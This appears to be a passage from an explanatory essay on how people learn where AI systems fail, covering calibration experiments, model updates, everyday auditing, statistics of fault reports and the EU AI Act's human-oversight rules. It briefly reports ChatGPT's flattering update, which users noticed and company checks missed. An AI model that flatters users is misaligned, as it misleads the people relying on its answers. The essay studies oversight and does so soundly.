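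The explanation may not have caused the extra mistakes. Only 42% of the group that saw it were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the other group. The study found no effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but with 48 participants it could easily have missed one. In an earlier pilot with eight people, the result was reversed. Mistakes appeared in 11% of the suggestions accepted by those who saw the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the others. The study is better evidence that understanding does not guarantee careful checking than that it makes people careless, because participants in both groups noticed that the assistant made mistakes, yet mistakes still ended up in their letters.

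### Learning where a system fails

Someone who can't check every output needs to know which ones to check. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn this, using a game set on an assembly line. An AI called Marvin labelled each object as defective or not. Players who accepted the label gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. They could instead ask for a guaranteed correct answer, which earned them nothing. The correct labels were random, so players could make money only by working out which objects Marvin got wrong, such as small circles.

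Players improved with practice when all of Marvin's mistakes fitted one simple pattern. They earned less when the pattern had two parts, such as red squares and small circles, and generally less when the objects had more visible features. The researchers had removed the lowest-scoring quarter of players to exclude people who weren't trying, so these results probably overstate how well people learn.

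Players hardly improved when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that didn't. The share who made the best choice stayed close to half. This agrees with the finding that random swaps made a feed's ranking hard to predict, but the payoffs may also have played a part. The average gain from accepting a label outside the pattern was

0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent

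compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no mistakes there. Players had little reason to trust Marvin even if they had found the pattern.

Language models rarely fail in simple patterns. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers trained a small language model to predict these revisions, then compared the predicted beliefs with the actual performance of eight models. In one case, seeing a model solve an economics problem made people more confident that it would answer a basic arithmetic question correctly, but it got the arithmetic wrong.

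Of the eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when trusting a wrong answer was as bad as rejecting a right one. It matched them worst when mistakes were so serious that a user would need to be 99% sure an answer was right before trusting it. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can perform worse in high-stakes use because people become overconfident in them. But the differences at those stakes are small, with GPT-4 scoring 0.379 and the other models between 0.381 and 0.392. The score there depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers. The scores therefore imply that people would give each of the eight models a roughly 60% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, which makes their expectations a poor basis for deciding what to check, whichever model they use.

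### What later studies found

All eight of those models are now out of date, and newer ones fail on different questions. In later work described in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect language models to do worse on questions that people find harder. If so, a mistake on an easy task should damage trust more than a mistake on a hard one.

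In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found little sign that people rely less on an AI tool after it fails at easy tasks than after it fails at hard ones. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it succeeded. Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Bids averaged 23 cents among people who had seen it fail on easy diagrams and 25 cents among those who had seen it fail on hard ones, but the difference was not significant.

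Bids fell by only 6 cents when failures in the examples rose from one in ten to five in ten. If the tool succeeded as often in use as it had in the examples, the value of a chance at 50 cents would have fallen by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. Participants wrote their own instructions to the tool when they used it, so they may have thought their own skill mattered as much as the tool's ability.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured the same caution directly. They had 240 people use a scripted AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have according to probability theory. They also carried beliefs over between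 tasks. For every 10 percentage points higher they rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some carry-over makes sense if a system's abilities are related, though Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational choice.

Slow revision matters most when a system changes. Suppose a user thinks a chatbot is right 80% of the time, as confidently as if they had seen it get eight out of ten answers right. An update then makes it worse, and only five of its next ten answers are right. By the standard calculation, the user's estimate should fall to (8 + 5) ÷ 20 = 65%. A user who revises half as much would still estimate 72.5%.

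An update can hurt users' performance even if it makes a system more accurate. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and the same colleagues had people play the Marvin game for 150 rounds, and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through. Players did better if the update only removed mistakes. If it also introduced mistakes on objects that Marvin used to get right, they did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to relearn the pattern of its mistakes.

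The paper illustrates the danger with a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but its mistakes are now on elderly patients. Suppose the doctor sees 1,000 patients and catches every mistake on younger ones by double-checking those predictions. If the old version made all 50 of its mistakes on younger patients, the doctor caught them all. The new version makes only 20 mistakes, but if they are all on elderly patients, the doctor misses every one.

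### What users notice and what they cannot see

The best case for lay oversight is that users try a system in far more situations than its developers can test. They know their own language, work and family, and can recognise mistakes about these that would look plausible to anyone else. In the earlier cases, users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and several faults in Claude that the companies' checks had missed.

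Users can also investigate a fault together. In 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over black ones. They tested this by posting tall images with a face at each end to see which one the preview showed. Twitter had found no racial bias when it tested the software before release. Its later analysis found a small preference for white faces, and the company cut back automatic cropping. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to describe how ordinary users detect and investigate harmful behaviour while using a product. The Twitter users were right about the direction of the bias, but they could not reliably judge its size from the examples that spread, since people tend to share the most striking ones.

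Many faults show up only when someone compares results across people. Suppose a lender's AI wrongly refuses 12% of qualified applicants from one district and 8% of those from elsewhere. Each applicant sees only their own decision and probably doesn't know the other applicants, so they are unlikely to notice the difference. By the formula used earlier for cooking videos, an investigator would need the results of about 880 qualified applicants from each group to detect it reliably, which the lender has on record.

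Users miss other faults because nothing seems wrong. Facebook users did not report missing posts when they assumed nobody had written them. People may also like a fault, as users who tried ChatGPT's flattering update before its release seem to have done. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is working properly.

### Counting reports from a million users

Even when most individual reports are wrong, the total can reveal a fault. Suppose a chatbot has a million users, and in a normal week 1% of them report a fault that doesn't exist. The company receives about 10,000 false reports. Then a real fault affects 5,000 people, half of whom report it:

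- True reports: 0.5 × 5,000 = 2,500
- False reports: 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950
- Total: 12,450

Only about 20% of the reports are true, so an engineer who reads a few at random will probably conclude that users are imagining things. But the total is 2,450 higher than usual. If people report independently, the standard deviation of the normal weekly total is

√(1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 99.5

The rise is nearly 25 times as large as this, far too large to be due to chance.

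This conclusion depends heavily on users' reports being independent, and shared folk theories make them less so. If someone claims in a popular post that the company has secretly weakened its chatbot, readers will look for signs of it and interpret ordinary mistakes as proof. If the post raises the rate of false reports from 1% to just 1.25%, there will be 12,500 reports even when nothing is wrong. These users may all be sincere, but they are partly repeating one person's theory.

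The effect of this dependence can be calculated. If ρ is the correlation between any two users' false reports, and n is the number of users, the standard deviation becomes

√(n × 0.01 × 0.99 × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

With a correlation of just 0.001, the standard deviation is about 3,150, so a rise of at least 2,450 would occur in about one week in five without any fault.

The fixed word puzzles showed that a description can change what people perceive. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports that messages modelled on those in the media had a similar effect on beliefs about chatbots. Neither experiment measured fault reports, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

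A company can partly solve this problem by checking which servers the reports come from. Suppose all 5,000 affected people are among 20,000 users whose requests go to one group of servers. Those users normally send about 200 false reports a week. They will now send about 2,650 reports, of which 94% are true. A rumour would raise reports across all the servers, since users don't know which ones they are using. The company can also give more weight to reports made before a theory became popular, and to specific symptoms that the theory did not mention. Outsiders usually lack the records to trace reports to servers.

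### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 concerns people whom an organisation has assigned to oversee a system, so it does not depend on ordinary users spotting faults. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply each system in a way that enables these people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

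1. understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
2. remain aware that people may rely on its output too much
3. interpret its output correctly
4. decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
5. intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

*EU AI Act Human Oversight*, an unofficial guide, notes that Article 26(2) makes the organisation using an AI system responsible for ensuring that its overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

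These requirements do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that postponed them, came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The delay is partly because the technical standards that would help companies comply are late. By October 2026, only one had come out, on quality management.

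Article 14 sensibly focuses on what a system can do, where it fails and how to stop it, without expecting overseers to work out its update rule. But a system that keeps learning can develop new limitations after its overseers have finished their training. Article 14 also sets out what overseers should be able to do, but not how to check that they can. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) takes up that problem. One possible test is to plant known mistakes in a system's output, as Rismani and colleagues did, and count how many the overseers catch. In their study, the group whose letters had more mistakes would have done better on a quiz about how the system works.

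### How well the remedies work

Training reliably improves understanding, but it does not always improve oversight. A short lesson helped people understand a music recommender, and the longer video helped people understand the writing assistant but not catch its mistakes. Training has a better record in driving. Rismani and colleagues cite research showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic, are better at overriding it when it behaves unsafely. The difference may be that a driver who understands cruise control can predict when it will fail, while knowing how a language model produces suggestions doesn't help a writer spot which one contains a spelling mistake.

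Explanations will probably help more if they focus on a system's failures. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling users how well an AI performs on particular types of cases. The Marvin game suggests why this could work, since players lost money on small circles for many rounds before they found a pattern that one sentence could have described. Specific warnings also helped in the apartment-pricing experiments, where a note about the unusual layout offset the harm done by showing people the formula. Feedback can also be specific to the user. People taught a robot slightly more after being told how far what it had learned differed from what they meant to teach.

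Bansal and colleagues' experiments show that an update can make people's knowledge of a system's failures out of date, but the researchers did not test whether notifying people of the update would prevent the damage. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners*, a summary of the research, recommends explaining how a model has changed when new mistakes are unavoidable. A useful notice would have to name the kinds of case the system now handles worse, which a company may not know. Developers can reduce the need for notices by penalising new mistakes during training. In tests on three prediction tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that they could often avoid some new mistakes with little loss of accuracy, though avoiding most of them reduced accuracy more.

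Expert audits provide the strongest evidence for faults that users can't see. Tests with automated accounts and large groups of volunteers measured the effects of TikTok's and YouTube's buttons, which no viewer could have done alone. But audits are expensive and cover only what the auditors thought to test, which is why OpenAI's own checks missed the flattery. User reports can show auditors where to look, and auditors can then check whether a reported fault is real and how many people it affects.

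There is the least evidence for a test mode, in which users could try things without changing the system. ChatGPT's temporary chats partly serve this purpose. But the chance to experiment did little to help people with the random mood meter or the simulated dogs. A test mode would probably have to set up the comparison for users, for example by showing several answers to the same question with memory on beside several with memory off.
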